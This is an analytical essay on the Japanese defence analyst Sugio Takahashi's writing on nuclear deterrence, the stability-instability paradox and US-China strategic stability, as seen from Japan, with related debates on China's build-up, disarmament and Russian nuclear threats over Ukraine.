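# Sugio Takahashi on Nuclear Deterrence, Strategic Stability and New Military Technology

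## Takahashi's career and the problem of deterrence for Japan

Sugio Takahashi (高橋杉雄) is a Japanese defence analyst who writes on nuclear strategy, the Japan-US alliance, and East Asian security. He works in Tokyo at the National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), the research institute of the Ministry of Defense, which also teaches officers of the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military (NIDS, 2026). His main works on nuclear questions are a 2017 paper on how stability between the United States and China could harm Japan, and a 2019 book, edited with Nobumasa Akiyama, on the end of "nuclear forgetting", their term for how Western thinking about the military role of nuclear weapons halted after the Cold War.

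Takahashi joined NIDS as an assistant researcher in 1997, after earning two degrees in political science at Waseda University. He received a further master's degree from George Washington University in 2006 and became a senior fellow in 2009, according to his author profile, *Takahashi Sugio*. His earliest publications deal with nuclear vulnerability and new technology, both of which he returned to in later work. NIDS's *TAKAHASHI Sugio* lists a 2002 article on American missile defence in the "post-MAD era" and a 2004 chapter on information technology and Japanese defence. MAD, or mutual assured destruction, was the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

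Unlike most academic writers on deterrence, Takahashi has worked inside the defence ministry, where he was deputy director of the Office of Strategic Planning from 2008 to 2016. According to the biographical note *Sugio Takahashi*, he belonged to the team that drafted the 2010 and 2013 National Defense Program Guidelines, then the top document of Japanese defence policy, and the guidelines for defence cooperation with the United States. He then ran the Policy Simulation Office at NIDS from 2016 to 2020. The team drafted the National Defense Program Guidelines for the cabinet, so they can't be read as Takahashi's own opinions, but he knows from practice which arguments about deterrence Japanese planners had to turn into missions and forces.

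He took up his present post recently. NIDS's *防衛研究所所属研究者専門分野一覧* (2026), a staff list dated 3 August, gives his rank as 上席研究官, a senior research post outside the institute's departments, and his fields as international security, contemporary military strategy and Japan-US relations. On 8 April NIDS still listed him in its Policy Studies Department. He was head of that department's defence policy office in 2022, according to the speakers' biographies in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *ウクライナ戦争に見る「核の忘却」の終わりの時代* (2022). Profiles that call him the head of a division are therefore probably out of date.

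Takahashi writes in a personal capacity. NIDS's *投稿のご案内* (2026) states that articles in the institute's journal give their authors' views, not those of NIDS or the ministry. His personal views are sometimes hard to separate from official ones, since some of his essays explain policies he helped write.

### Punishment, denial and a borrowed threat

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act. A state can threaten punishment, so that the adversary expects damage that would outweigh any gain from attacking, or it can rely on denial, making an attack unlikely to succeed. Punishment in its most extreme form requires nuclear weapons that can reach an enemy's cities. Denial relies on interceptors, submarines, ground troops and air bases that can keep operating under fire.

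Japan relies on both deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment, but has its own means only for denial. According to The Japan Times's (2023) summary of the December 2022 National Defense Strategy, deterrence by denial means denying an adversary the prospect of operational success, and deterrence by punishment means American extended deterrence, with nuclear weapons at its core. Extended deterrence, or the nuclear umbrella, is a state's promise to deter attacks on an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Japan's own contribution is limited by what the Government of Japan's *National Defense Strategy* calls an "exclusively defense-oriented policy" and by a commitment not to become a military power that threatens others. Japan Today's *Japan eyes stronger denial capabilities with U.S. under defense policy* cited government sources who said that the next version of the strategy might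 include a commitment to stronger "capabilities to deny" aggression, in coordination with the United States.

The reason Japan has no nuclear punishment of its own is partly legal and partly a matter of declared policy. In December 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato formulated the three non-nuclear principles:

- Japan will not possess nuclear weapons.
- Japan will not produce them.
- Japan will not permit their introduction onto its territory.

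The Diet, Japan's parliament, adopted the principles in 1971 as "national policy". *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* (Albessard 2026) points out that this gives them great political weight but no legal force, and successive Liberal Democratic Party governments declined to write them into law. Japan does have binding obligations under the Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955, which restricts nuclear energy to peaceful purposes, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it ratified in 1976.

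In January 1968 Sato presented the non-nuclear principles as one of four pillars of nuclear policy, beside disarmament diplomacy, peaceful nuclear energy and the American umbrella. By Albessard's account, he did so partly to keep the principles from overshadowing the umbrella. Many Japanese seem comfortable with the combination. Albessard cites survey work by Akiyama and two colleagues in which 66.8% of Japanese people in 2023 supported efforts toward nuclear disarmament and 85% wanted to keep extended nuclear deterrence. The principles affect deterrence in different ways. The bans on possession and production leave Japan dependent on American weapons. The ban on introduction limits how visibly the United States can back its nuclear guarantee on Japanese soil, and it is the one that Japanese politicians and analysts were disputing in 2026.

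### Why the promise is hard to believe

The nuclear umbrella has always depended more on political assurances than on treaty text. Neither the original alliance of 1952 nor the Security Treaty of 1960 explicitly mentions nuclear protection. China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, and the following January Sato got President Lyndon Johnson to reaffirm the American guarantee. Sato told the Americans that he could not report this publicly because opposition to nuclear weapons in Japan was too strong.

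If an attacker could not hit back at the United States, an American promise to retaliate on Japan's behalf would carry fairly little risk for Americans, and the attacker would have good reason to take it seriously. But if the attacker has a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate, an American president who used nuclear weapons for Japan would have to expect some of the surviving weapons to land on American cities. Neither the attacker nor Japan can be sure whether the president would go ahead anyway.

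The guess matters more for Japan than for most allies because Japan has three nuclear-armed neighbours. Albessard writes of "three nuclear fronts": China, whose arsenal is growing at an unprecedented pace and with little openness; North Korea, which is consolidating its position as a nuclear power; and Russia, whose leaders have used nuclear threats since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. One verbal guarantee has to cover all three, although they pose different problems. The more certain a neighbour's ability to retaliate against the American homeland, the more an American president would have to risk for Japan.

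The promise has to reassure the Japanese government as well as deter Beijing, Pyongyang and Moscow. Tokyo could conclude that the umbrella is unreliable even while its adversaries remain cautious, and it would then have no easy substitute. The foreign and defence ministries studied the nuclear option several times, most notably in 1968, 1970 and 1995, and according to Albessard none of those studies recommended a weapons programme. One reason that is still persuasive is that Japan could hardly build a weapon without its neighbours noticing, so it would be most exposed in the years before the weapon was ready.

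Doubts about the United States have grown, and Albessard connects them with Donald Trump's policies since January 2025. In March 2026 the Japan Institute of International Affairs, a Tokyo think tank, wrote in *「インド太平洋における伝統的安全保障」最終報告書* that the durability and reliability of the American commitment were wavering and that Japan could no longer rely on its old assumptions. These are judgements about political reliability. No peacetime evidence can settle whether a president would accept the risk to American cities, which is why the argument has gone on since the 1960s.

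### Strategic stability

Strategic stability usually means a condition in which nuclear rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for more nuclear weapons. *A Precarious Triangle* (Schoff and Li 2017), a Carnegie Endowment report on a workshop of American, Chinese and Japanese experts, divides the traditional American concept into three parts. First-strike stability exists when neither side has an incentive to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a crisis or a conventional war. Crisis stability is broader and exists when no country has an incentive to be the first to use military force of any kind. Arms-race stability exists when neither rival expects to gain an advantage over the other by enlarging its nuclear arsenal.

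One of these can exist without the others. Two states may both regard a nuclear first strike as suicidal and still see an advantage in being the first to fire conventional missiles or land troops on a disputed island. Participants in the Carnegie workshop generally agreed that first-strike stability between the United States and China was not an immediate concern, but Schoff and Li judged crisis stability and arms-race stability to be fragile.

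The participants agreed that strategic stability applies only where there is a plausible path to war (it would be meaningless between Britain and France), but the Chinese scholars also wanted it to cover general political relations, including economic and diplomatic ones. The American government had added to the difficulty by making "strategic stability" with China an explicit aim in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review without defining it. Takahashi tried to redefine the term in the Japanese background paper he wrote for the workshop. For Japan, the traditional definition has an obvious gap, because it describes the incentives of the two nuclear rivals but not how their stability affects an ally of one of them.

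### Takahashi's starting point: deterrence below the level of war

Takahashi published two essays in 2012 to explain the new Guidelines. They focus on the "gray zone", the official term for disputes over territory, sovereignty and economic interests that are neither peace nor war, and hardly mention nuclear weapons. *Japan's Defense Policy and the Future of the Japan-US Alliance* (April 2012) begins with the origins of deterrence theory. Strategists developed the theory to stop a tense peace between the United States and the Soviet Union from turning into all-out war, and they recognised two situations in which deterrence would fail. In a fait accompli, the challenger changes the situation before the defender has time to respond. In a limited probe, the challenger pushes a little at a time to find out where the defender's commitment begins.

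He thought both described Japan's position in the East China Sea. In *Crafting Deterrence and Defense*, written for the Tokyo Foundation in October 2012, he called a large-scale Chinese amphibious invasion of Japan "inconceivable", given economic interdependence and the strength of the alliance. He worried more about "opportunistic creeping expansion", in which China would take advantage of any gap in Japan's presence. On the Korean peninsula, he likewise expected not a second Korean War but low-level provocations, such as the sinking of the South Korean warship Cheonan and the shelling of Yeonpyeong Island in 2010.

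The 2010 Guidelines proposed "dynamic deterrence" as the remedy. This shifted the focus of Japan's defence concept from the number of platforms and personnel to their use in constant surveillance, intelligence gathering and exercises, which were meant to leave a challenger no opening at any place or time. Takahashi held that this differed from deterrence by punishment or denial, because those aim to prevent an armed attack, while dynamic deterrence aims to prevent actions short of one.

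The distinction seems less sharp than he suggested. A challenger who holds back because a probe has "little probability of success" is still responding to denial, but at a lower level of violence. The more substantial new idea is that forces deter through what they do every day rather than what they could do in a war. Takahashi's argument for this is conceptual, and neither essay offers a case in which steady patrols turned a challenger back. He also counted peacekeeping and disaster relief abroad among the activities that deter, but it is not obvious how those would discourage a probe near Japan's islands.

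In these essays, Takahashi was fairly confident about the United States. Washington was then facing automatic budget cuts, but he cited figures from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, showing that defence spending had fallen by 31% after the Korean War, 28% after Vietnam and 31% after the Cold War, against a prospective 17% at worst this time. He was more concerned that a strategic shock might pull American attention away from Asia, as the attacks of September 2001 had done, and that Chinese missiles could reach the American bases in Japan, which he wanted the allies to harden. He did not discuss whether the United States would risk its own cities.

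Some of this is now out of date. Takahashi forecast that a major conventional war was unlikely "at least over the coming five years", and for East Asia he was right. But by December 2022 the Japanese government was justifying counterstrike capability (conventional missiles that can hit military targets on an attacker's territory) as "a key to deterring invasion against Japan", a contingency Takahashi had set aside.

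Official concern about the gray zone had begun to grow well before that. Takahashi (2014), in *日本の防衛政策の現状と課題*, a paper on the state of Japan's defence policy, noted that the Guidelines were becoming outdated more quickly. The government had issued them in 1976, 1995, 2004, 2010 and 2013, and he attributed the shrinking intervals to the pace of change in East Asia. He also quoted the passages on the gray zone from the last two versions. In 2010 the government described disputes that were growing in number but stopped short of armed conflict. In 2013 it wrote that such situations in the Asia-Pacific tended to drag on and might become more serious.

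## 2017: how stability between the United States and China could harm Japan

Takahashi argued against the traditional definition of strategic stability in *Redefining Strategic Stability: A Japanese View*, one of three background papers that Carnegie commissioned for a two-day workshop in Washington in late May 2017. Ambassador Linton Brooks wrote the American paper, and Tong Zhao of the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy wrote the Chinese one. According to Schoff and Li, American and Chinese scholars had written widely about stability between their two countries but had paid far less attention to Japan. No three-way dialogue had systematically discussed whether that stability might encourage China to use force against Japan.

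The participants generally agreed that China could retaliate against the United States with nuclear weapons. They disagreed about whether Washington should accept this or try to limit the damage China could do. Accepting it would mean recognising mutual vulnerability, in which each side can inflict unacceptable nuclear damage on the other, whoever strikes first. A few Japanese participants felt strongly that, although some mutual vulnerability might be unavoidable, it would endanger Japan if it thoroughly deterred the United States from using nuclear weapons in the region. Schoff and Li do not name them, so the remark can't be attributed to Takahashi, though he makes a similar argument in his paper.

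### The stability-instability paradox

The Japanese worry rests on the stability-instability paradox, the idea that a stable nuclear balance can make conventional war or coercion below the nuclear level look safer. Its most cited version is in a 1965 essay by the American strategist Glenn Snyder. Masahiro Kurita explains in *Revisiting Strategic Stability* that Snyder had Cold War Europe in mind. NATO expected to lose a conventional war there, so it threatened nuclear retaliation against the Soviet homeland. Once the Soviet Union could strike back, carrying out that threat would have been suicidal, and Western strategists feared that Moscow would feel free to use its stronger army.

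A simple calculation illustrates the mechanism, using made-up numbers that are not estimates for China or Japan. Suppose an attack would gain the attacker 10 units of value and a nuclear war would lose it 1,000. If the attacker thinks the attack carries a 2% risk of nuclear war, the expected loss is 20, which exceeds the gain. If it thinks the risk is only 0.5%, the expected loss is 5, so it expects to gain overall, even though a nuclear war would be just as terrible. The break-even risk is 1%.

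Takahashi defines the paradox slightly differently from Snyder. In his paper, mutual deterrence at the strategic level leads a challenger to act aggressively in its region because it expects the other side to hold back for fear that the conflict will intensify or widen. He thought that if the United States explicitly accepted mutual vulnerability, China might make bolder moves, from the gray zone up to conventional conflict. Part of the danger was that China might be overconfident that it had deterred an American response. He had raised the paradox in a 2010 article in a Japanese journal.

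### Europe's theory in Asia's seas

Takahashi otherwise defines strategic stability conventionally, as crisis stability and arms-race stability, but he objects to applying that definition unchanged to East Asia. During the Cold War, he wrote, Japanese strategists were in a "receiving mode". They translated and explained American theory but added little of their own, partly because of the nuclear taboo after Hiroshima and Nagasaki and partly because Japan's military situation was so different from Europe's.

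In Europe, NATO needed nuclear weapons as an "equalizer" against larger Soviet forces, so its strategists worked out in detail how a war might escalate from conventional fighting to tactical and then strategic nuclear weapons. In Asia, ships and aircraft mattered more than tanks, and the United States was far ahead in both. American nuclear weapons only had to deter the Soviet Union from using its own against a superior American navy, and their existence was enough to do that.

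The one time Japan intervened in nuclear strategy fits this account. When the superpowers negotiated over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, they discussed moving some out of Europe instead of eliminating them everywhere. Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone told President Ronald Reagan that Japan could not accept this. Soviet SS-20 missiles in the Far East would have offset the naval superiority on which Japan relied.

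Takahashi's premise in 2017 was that this superiority was eroding. China was building missiles, aircraft and ships to keep American forces out of the Western Pacific or make it too dangerous for them to operate there, which American planners call anti-access/area-denial capability. East Asia, the second front of the Cold War, could now be the first front.

### The asymmetry of vulnerability

Takahashi took a second argument from a 2013 publication by Taku Ishikawa, another Japanese nuclear strategist. China and North Korea had road-mobile missiles that could hit targets throughout the region and were hard to find and destroy. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had no comparable strike forces and could not put those missiles at risk. Ishikawa called this an asymmetry in vulnerability. American strike forces made up for it because they could hold the full range of Chinese and North Korean targets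 at risk for the allies.

The arrangement could fail if China deterred the United States from using nuclear weapons, or if it destroyed the American bases, aircraft and carriers in the region at the start of a war. Either would leave the allies exposed, which is why they are sensitive to "de-coupling", the separation of American security from their own. Takahashi concluded that strategic stability between Washington and Beijing, if it stood alone, could significantly harm allies. He wanted any new definition of strategic stability to cover both the regional and intercontinental balances.

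He offered two ways to correct the imbalance. The allies could acquire prompt strike forces of their own, which would make vulnerability in the region mutual, or they could deploy missile defences robust enough to make both sides invulnerable, "setting aside the cost issue", which is a significant omission. The first option also has a problem. By his own account of crisis stability, a country with a vulnerable strike force gives its rival an incentive to attack first and disarm it. Japanese missiles would therefore help only if they could survive a Chinese first strike, and he did not discuss how they would. Japan began buying strike missiles some years later.

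### How many warheads make vulnerability mutual?

Takahashi also doubted that the United States and China were mutually vulnerable in 2017. During the Cold War, mutual vulnerability had implied "assured destruction", which he took to mean hundreds of warheads or more. He put China's strategic force at 20 to 40 warheads, less than 1% of the 6,000 that the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty had allowed each superpower. He argued that if the Soviet Union had possessed only 40 strategic missiles, Washington would have considered the balance greatly in its favour.

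He thought that calling this mutual vulnerability would have two bad effects. First, Asian allies would infer that the United States valued them less than it had valued its European allies, for whom it had faced a far larger arsenal. Second, it would give other countries an attainable target. A state would give up if it needed 1,500 warheads, or even 200, before Washington accepted mutual vulnerability with it, but if 20 were enough, North Korea or Iran might manage to build them.

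The objection about allies is plausible, because reassurance depends on what the allies believe. The objection about proliferation is weaker. Takahashi gave no evidence that any government sizes its arsenal by American declarations, and North Korea had reasons to build missiles regardless of what Washington declared. The numerical argument is also hard to reconcile with the paradox. An American president deciding whether to defend a small Japanese island would presumably worry about losing a handful of cities, even if strategists had once reserved the term for the loss of hundreds. If so, much of the harm Takahashi feared would come from the weapons themselves, and refusing to acknowledge mutual vulnerability would prevent only part of it. A 2022 paper from the Carnegie Endowment supported the opposing case, sketching four benefits of publicly declaring mutual vulnerability with China.

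His last challenge was the risk of an arms race among the United States, Russia and China. Three rivals cannot settle on equal numbers of weapons as easily as two can, because each has to worry that the other two will join forces against it. If their arsenals were about the same size, all three would therefore have a reason to build more. In 2017 this was a future problem, which would arise if China kept building or if the United States and Russia kept cutting.

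### The Chinese and American papers

Takahashi saw Japan as exposed, but Zhao saw it as a contributor to an American first strike. Chinese experts regard a secure second-strike capability as the fundamental guarantee of national security, and Zhao listed ways Japan might weaken it. Japan was developing SM-3 interceptors jointly with the United States and hosted two American missile-defence radars. The Japanese navy had the strongest anti-submarine force in the region and sat beside the straits that Chinese missile submarines had to pass through to reach the Pacific. The navy was also working with the US Navy to upgrade an underwater listening system dating from the Cold War.

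American officials replied that their homeland defences were meant for North Korea and were too small to stop a Chinese attack. Zhao answered that because North Korea borders China, a system able to intercept North Korean missiles on their way to the continental United States could probably engage Chinese ones too, especially those based in the north-east. He added that a Chinese planner would expect only a small portion of China's estimated 45 to 53 intercontinental missiles to survive a first strike. North Korea might be able to build about that many missiles itself, in which case a defence large enough to stop them would also be large enough to stop China's retaliation. Beijing also feared technical breakthroughs that would come too quickly for it to respond.

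Brooks accepted that American homeland defences present China with a "security trilemma", in which steps aimed at North Korea or Iran look to Beijing like steps against China. He thought regional systems should not in principle have this effect, because they can't deal with strategic-range missiles. Zhao disagreed, since advanced SM-3s might in future engage intercontinental missiles, and regional defences could blunt the shorter-range nuclear weapons that China might use against American bases. On Zhao's account, the robust defences in Takahashi's remedy, which would make Japan safer regionally, also push China to build more at the strategic level.

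Zhao took seriously the Japanese worry that a stable nuclear relationship with the United States might embolden China, citing a 2015 paper by Takahashi as evidence of it. In his account, Beijing believed that this risk gave Tokyo an inherent interest in undermining that stability. He held that Japanese concern was part of the reason the Obama administration never openly acknowledged mutual vulnerability. Brooks, from the American side, similarly attributed this reticence to Washington's fear of weakening allies' confidence in the nuclear umbrella. Japanese anxieties had evidently influenced American policy before Takahashi wrote about them for Carnegie.

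Brooks's definition of strategic stability went further than Takahashi's in one respect. He defined it as a situation in which war of any kind between major powers is unlikely and rule-based behaviour is the norm, because he thought a nuclear war would almost certainly grow out of a conventional one. But he treated stability as a matter between two players, and saw stability among several nuclear states as mostly the sum of the stability between each pair. This approach leaves out non-nuclear allies, a gap Takahashi wanted to fill.

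### If a conventional war could turn nuclear

The paradox assumes that the nuclear and conventional levels are fairly separate. If a conventional war could become nuclear without anyone planning it, an attacker would still have reason to fear escalation after the American threat of deliberate nuclear use had lost its credibility.

Suppose the original 2% risk in the illustration consists of a 1.5% chance that an American president decides to use nuclear weapons and a 0.5% chance that the war gets out of control. If mutual vulnerability removes the first risk, only 0.5% remains and the attack is worthwhile. But if the chance of losing control is 1.2% instead, the expected loss is 12, and the attack is not worthwhile even though no president would choose to escalate.

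Both companion papers describe how this might happen. Brooks wrote that many American analysts believe China's nuclear and conventional forces share command systems. The United States normally attacks an enemy's conventional command systems in war, so an American strike could look like an attempt to disarm China. Zhao described Chinese experts who would consider destroying American early-warning satellites early in a regional war, to protect conventional missiles from interception. Washington would probably see that as a major escalation, because the same satellites warn of nuclear attack.

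There is some historical support for this. The Warsaw Pact never invaded Western Europe during decades of mutual vulnerability. Kurita notes that the reasons are disputed, and that the Soviet Union may never have wanted to invade. One Western school of thought nevertheless held that even the slightest risk of all-out nuclear war was enough to deter a conventional attack. Some American and Japanese participants at the Carnegie workshop similarly spoke of a "potential desirability of instability", while the Chinese participants rejected the premise. The drawback is that this kind of deterrence depends on a real risk of nuclear war.

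So the paradox is weakest for a large war and stronger for small moves. A probe near a disputed island might gain only 1 unit, so it would stop being worthwhile at a 0.1% risk of nuclear war but would still be worthwhile at 0.05%. Once the challenger has moved, the defender has to decide whether to escalate, and Washington and Tokyo then have to consider the risk of losing control, as Beijing does. Kurita discusses a version of the paradox that works this way, which the political scientist S. Paul Kapur developed from the conflict between India and Pakistan. Pakistan, the weaker side, could support violence in Kashmir because India feared that a full conventional reply might end in nuclear war. Kapur's version therefore requires a serious risk of escalation, unlike Snyder's, which requires a low one.

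Takahashi's definition, in which the challenger counts on the other side's fear of escalation, seems closer to Kapur's, but he takes from Snyder the expectation that a stronger China will exploit its conventional advantage. Takahashi did not separate the two ideas, though they lead to different predictions. Under Snyder's logic the danger is a major attack, while under Kapur's it is persistent pressure short of open war, the contingency Takahashi had put first in 2012.

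A risk also deters only if the attacker believes in it. Zhao wrote that China drew a very clear line between nuclear and conventional weapons under Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, and that its strategists had less experience than those of the superpowers with crises slipping out of control. Sundquist (2024) goes further, arguing that China's nuclear strategists have long based their doctrine on a strong form of the paradox. If so, Chinese leaders might greatly underestimate the risk, and Takahashi's worry about overconfidence would be justified. But Zhao did see Chinese experts becoming more alert to accidental escalation.

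Takahashi's paper does not test any of this against Chinese behaviour, and it gives no example of China becoming bolder because its nuclear position had improved. The Chinese pressure in the East China Sea that worried him in 2012 came when, by his own count, China's arsenal was too small for mutual vulnerability, so something else must explain at least part of it.

### China's build-up and the 2021 chapter

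Takahashi returned to the subject in April 2021 in "Strategic Stability and the Impact of China's Modernizing Strategic Strike Forces", a chapter in Smith and Bolt's *China's Strategic Arsenal*. An Air University Press review of the book describes the chapter as a Japanese perspective on the paradox and on regional stability. In *Surveying The Literature*, Costlow (2021) called the book a useful snapshot but warned that it might soon be obsolete, because most contributors had relied on 2019 data that had already changed by 2020.

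The chapter also contains an argument absent from the 2017 paper. In *Digging Deep Into China’s Motivations and Intentions*, Zhao (2021) wrote that Takahashi had suggested China might be expanding its arsenal to manage escalation. In Zhao's explanation, a threat of massive retaliation can deter a massive attack but is less believable against a small one. A state that wants to answer a limited nuclear strike in kind needs more varied and more accurate weapons. Zhao added that such weapons would also let China strike first on a limited scale, though its growing conventional strength gave it less reason to.

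The numbers in both works were soon out of date. Kakihara (2026), in *The Strategic Intent behind China's Nuclear Buildup*, cites American estimates that China's total stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and will pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. China has also been building more than 300 new missile silos. The count closest to Takahashi's covers only strategic warheads. Hirohito Ogi, a former defence ministry official, wrote in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *How should Japan respond to China's nuclear threat?* (2026) that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates these grew from 144 in 2020 to 348 in 2025.

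China now has well over 200 warheads, which undercuts Takahashi's objections based on the small size of its arsenal. He had argued that a bar of 200 warheads would discourage a would-be nuclear power, so recognising mutual vulnerability with Beijing would no longer set a bar that North Korea could easily reach. Nor could Asian allies complain that a few dozen warheads had been enough to intimidate Washington. The problem of three nuclear rivals, however, has become pressing. The Carnegie Endowment paper raised the question of how Russia or China could be persuaded to accept limits below the total that the United States would want to deter both.

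The stability-instability paradox has become more widely accepted among Japanese analysts. Kakihara argues that China's nuclear build-up "institutionalizes" it, since a China that can threaten the American homeland makes it riskier for the United States to intervene over Taiwan and gains freedom of action nearby. Kurita is more cautious. He regards the rivalry between the United States and China as the only current one in which the challenger might also be the stronger conventional power, but he points out that Snyder's version of the paradox creates no new instability. It restores something like the balance that would exist without nuclear weapons, so the result depends on conventional forces. That gives Japan a reason to strengthen its own forces whether or not Washington acknowledges "mutual vulnerability", and Ogi also puts conventional strength first.

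Ogi adds a threat that Takahashi hardly considered in his 2017 paper. China might use regional nuclear weapons to coerce Japan directly, for example by warning Tokyo not to let American forces use their bases in a war over Taiwan. So far China seems poorly equipped for this. Its intermediate-range nuclear systems grew only from 76 to 100 between 2020 and 2025, and the DF-26 missile reportedly carries warheads of up to 300 kilotons, which would be hard to pass off as a limited strike. But the US Department of Defense assesses that China is seeking warheads of under 10 kilotons. With those, China could threaten limited nuclear use in the region, where Takahashi had mainly expected conventional and gray-zone pressure.

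## 2019 to 2026: the book on the end of "nuclear forgetting" and the debate it joined

Takahashi wrote his 2017 paper for a workshop with American and Chinese specialists, but his next major work on nuclear weapons was for Japanese readers. From 2015 to 2017 the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo ran a research project on the changing role of nuclear weapons, and in June 2019 Keiso Shobo published the results as 『「核の忘却」の終わり』 (*The End of Nuclear Forgetting*). Takahashi edited the book with Nobumasa Akiyama, a Hitotsubashi University professor who works on non-proliferation and once served at Japan's mission to the international organisations in Vienna.

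### What the West forgot

In *The End of Nuclear Forgetting*, Akiyama, Takahashi and colleagues (2019) started from the observation that nuclear war between major powers became less likely after the Cold War. People expected nuclear weapons to matter less, and discussion of their role in security largely stopped, at least in the West. In announcing the book's launch, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation treated President Barack Obama's 2009 Prague speech as the symbol of those hopes. Global and regional tensions then rose, and strategists began rebuilding the theory they had neglected.

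Akiyama gave a fuller account on his own in January 2020 in *「核の忘却」の終わりと核をめぐる世界の分裂*, an article for the magazine of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. He wrote that American officials, having "won" the Cold War, made policy on the assumption that nuclear weapons would play a shrinking role. Meanwhile, Russia and China improved their forces and showed signs of lowering the threshold for using them. Russia adopted the idea of using a nuclear weapon early in a regional conflict to keep the United States out, and China built intermediate-range missiles that could obstruct American forces in East Asia. American strategists then blamed themselves for this "nuclear forgetting". Akiyama thought one could see the Trump administration's 2018 plan for low-yield warheads as part of an effort to recover from it.

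The "nuclear forgetting" thesis fits strategists better than governments. In 2010, a year after the Prague speech, the United States and Japan set up the Extended Deterrence Dialogue, their first forum devoted to the nuclear umbrella. Albessard writes that the speech had worried allies and that Washington responded by reassuring them. So officials were talking more about nuclear deterrence at the height of the supposed forgetting, if only because allies feared losing it. Akiyama was also more definite about Russian doctrine than the evidence justifies. The NIDS analyst Yuji Maeda notes in *Modern Warfare and the Nuclear Shadow* (2025) that specialists still disagree about whether Russia has a doctrine for fighting a nuclear war.

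### Takahashi's part in the book

Seven authors contributed. Takahashi and Akiyama wrote the prologue together, on the "revival" of nuclear weapons. Takahashi wrote the first chapter, on how the United States rebuilt its nuclear strategy, and the epilogue on Japan. The other chapters were:

- Yu Koizumi on Russia and its version of a "de-escalation" strategy
- Ken Jimbo on China's move from "minimal deterrence" to "assured retaliation"
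- Hirofumi Tosaki on NATO
- Masahiro Kurita on India and Pakistan
- Motohiro Tsuchiya on nuclear control and cybersecurity
- Akiyama on nuclear weapons as "weapons of order", and on the moral division over them

Takahashi's first chapter covers the assumptions behind Cold War nuclear strategy, how they changed afterwards, and the problems that remained once nuclear weapons had regained their importance. His epilogue covers Japan's declared policy on extended deterrence, then North Korea, then China. Its subtitle describes Japan's security environment as the most challenging in the world. The foundation's public summaries list these subjects but not his conclusions, so his 2017 paper is still the better guide to how he reasons about China.

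The two positions on record from the book both continue arguments from that paper. According to Maeda, Akiyama and Takahashi hold that the stability-instability paradox is still important for analysing Europe and East Asia, where the United States maintains its nuclear umbrella. The authors together also refused to apply Cold War deterrence theory unchanged, because the role of nuclear weapons depends on the region and the adversary. Takahashi had raised much the same objection about strategic stability.

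Takahashi's colleagues now use the book's vocabulary. In the preface to a 2024 volume on nuclear weapons, NIDS described an age of "nuclear forgetting" that gave way to a "revival" of nuclear weapons amid great-power competition. Maeda uses the term for the same period and cites the book for it. This suggests that the book influenced how Japanese defence analysts divide recent history into periods, though they may disagree about what Japan should do.

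### The objection from Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Disarmament scholars object to reliance on deterrence in general rather than to this book in particular. In *核兵器のない世界のために* (2024), Kimiaki Kawai and colleagues, most of them at Nagasaki University, wrote that the fear of nuclear use had stimulated a policy debate about reducing the risk, but that this debate took reliance on deterrence for granted. They cited a 2018 report by a panel of eminent persons, which accepted that nuclear deterrence might promote stability in some circumstances but called it a dangerous long-term basis for global security.

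A 2025 booklet from the Hiroshima Peace Institute describes dependence on nuclear weapons as a pathology. One contributor, the film-maker Hideaki Ito, wrote about people harmed by nuclear weapons in peacetime. Between March and December 1954, after American hydrogen-bomb tests in the Pacific, Japanese inspectors recorded 992 cases of contaminated vessels. Fallout from tests in Nevada also spread across the United States. Ito concluded that nuclear weapons had sacrificed citizens instead of protecting them. Assessing deterrence only by the wars it may have prevented leaves these people out.

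The foundation anticipated part of this in its launch announcement for the book, writing that recognising the end of nuclear forgetting did not mean rejecting disarmament or settling comfortably into dependence on deterrence. One of the book's messages was that deterrence and arms control should no longer be treated as separate subjects. Akiyama made this somewhat more concrete in his 2020 article, where he called for Russia, China, the United States and willing states such as Japan to work on transparency, confidence-building and ways to prevent nuclear use through misunderstanding. He also suggested examining nuclear use against legal standards such as necessity, proportionality and the law of war.

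That answers the charge of neglecting disarmament, but most of Akiyama's measures would make deterrence safer without ending it, so the Nagasaki objection still applies. In a 2023 paper, Fumihiko Yoshida and colleagues described a sharp confrontation between "idealists", who support the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and "realists", who do not. The two camps may be closer than that suggests. Akiyama drew on the work of the same panel as the Nagasaki scholars, and one can consistently think that deterrence sometimes keeps the peace and that relying on it indefinitely is dangerous. The remaining dispute is over whether studying deterrence more seriously prolongs that reliance, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle it.

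### Ukraine as a test

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than three years after the book came out. On 15 April 2022 the authors recorded two discussions for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. Akiyama chaired the first, on the war and the end of nuclear forgetting, with Koizumi, Takahashi and Tosaki. Takahashi chaired the second, on disarmament and arms control, with Akiyama and Tosaki. In its introduction, the foundation recalled the book's argument that states were coming to see nuclear weapons as usable, and wrote that the invasion had made the issue more real. This was the foundation's own framing and shouldn't be taken as Takahashi's assessment of the war.

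Russia's threats were frequent and explicit. Days before the invasion, President Vladimir Putin watched a large exercise by Russia's nuclear forces. On the day it began, he warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never seen, and he soon put the nuclear forces on high alert. Russia later rehearsed launches of tactical nuclear weapons near Ukraine and stationed some in Belarus. In November 2024 it loosened its stated conditions for nuclear use from a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state to one that posed a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity.

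Maeda distinguishes between deterrence and compellence as possible effects of these threats. Compellence means forcing an adversary to do something, in this case to stop arming Ukraine. It failed, and Maeda thinks this was because a nuclear strike would have been so out of proportion to the aim of halting supplies that few believed the threat. Ukraine even sent troops into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 without provoking nuclear use.

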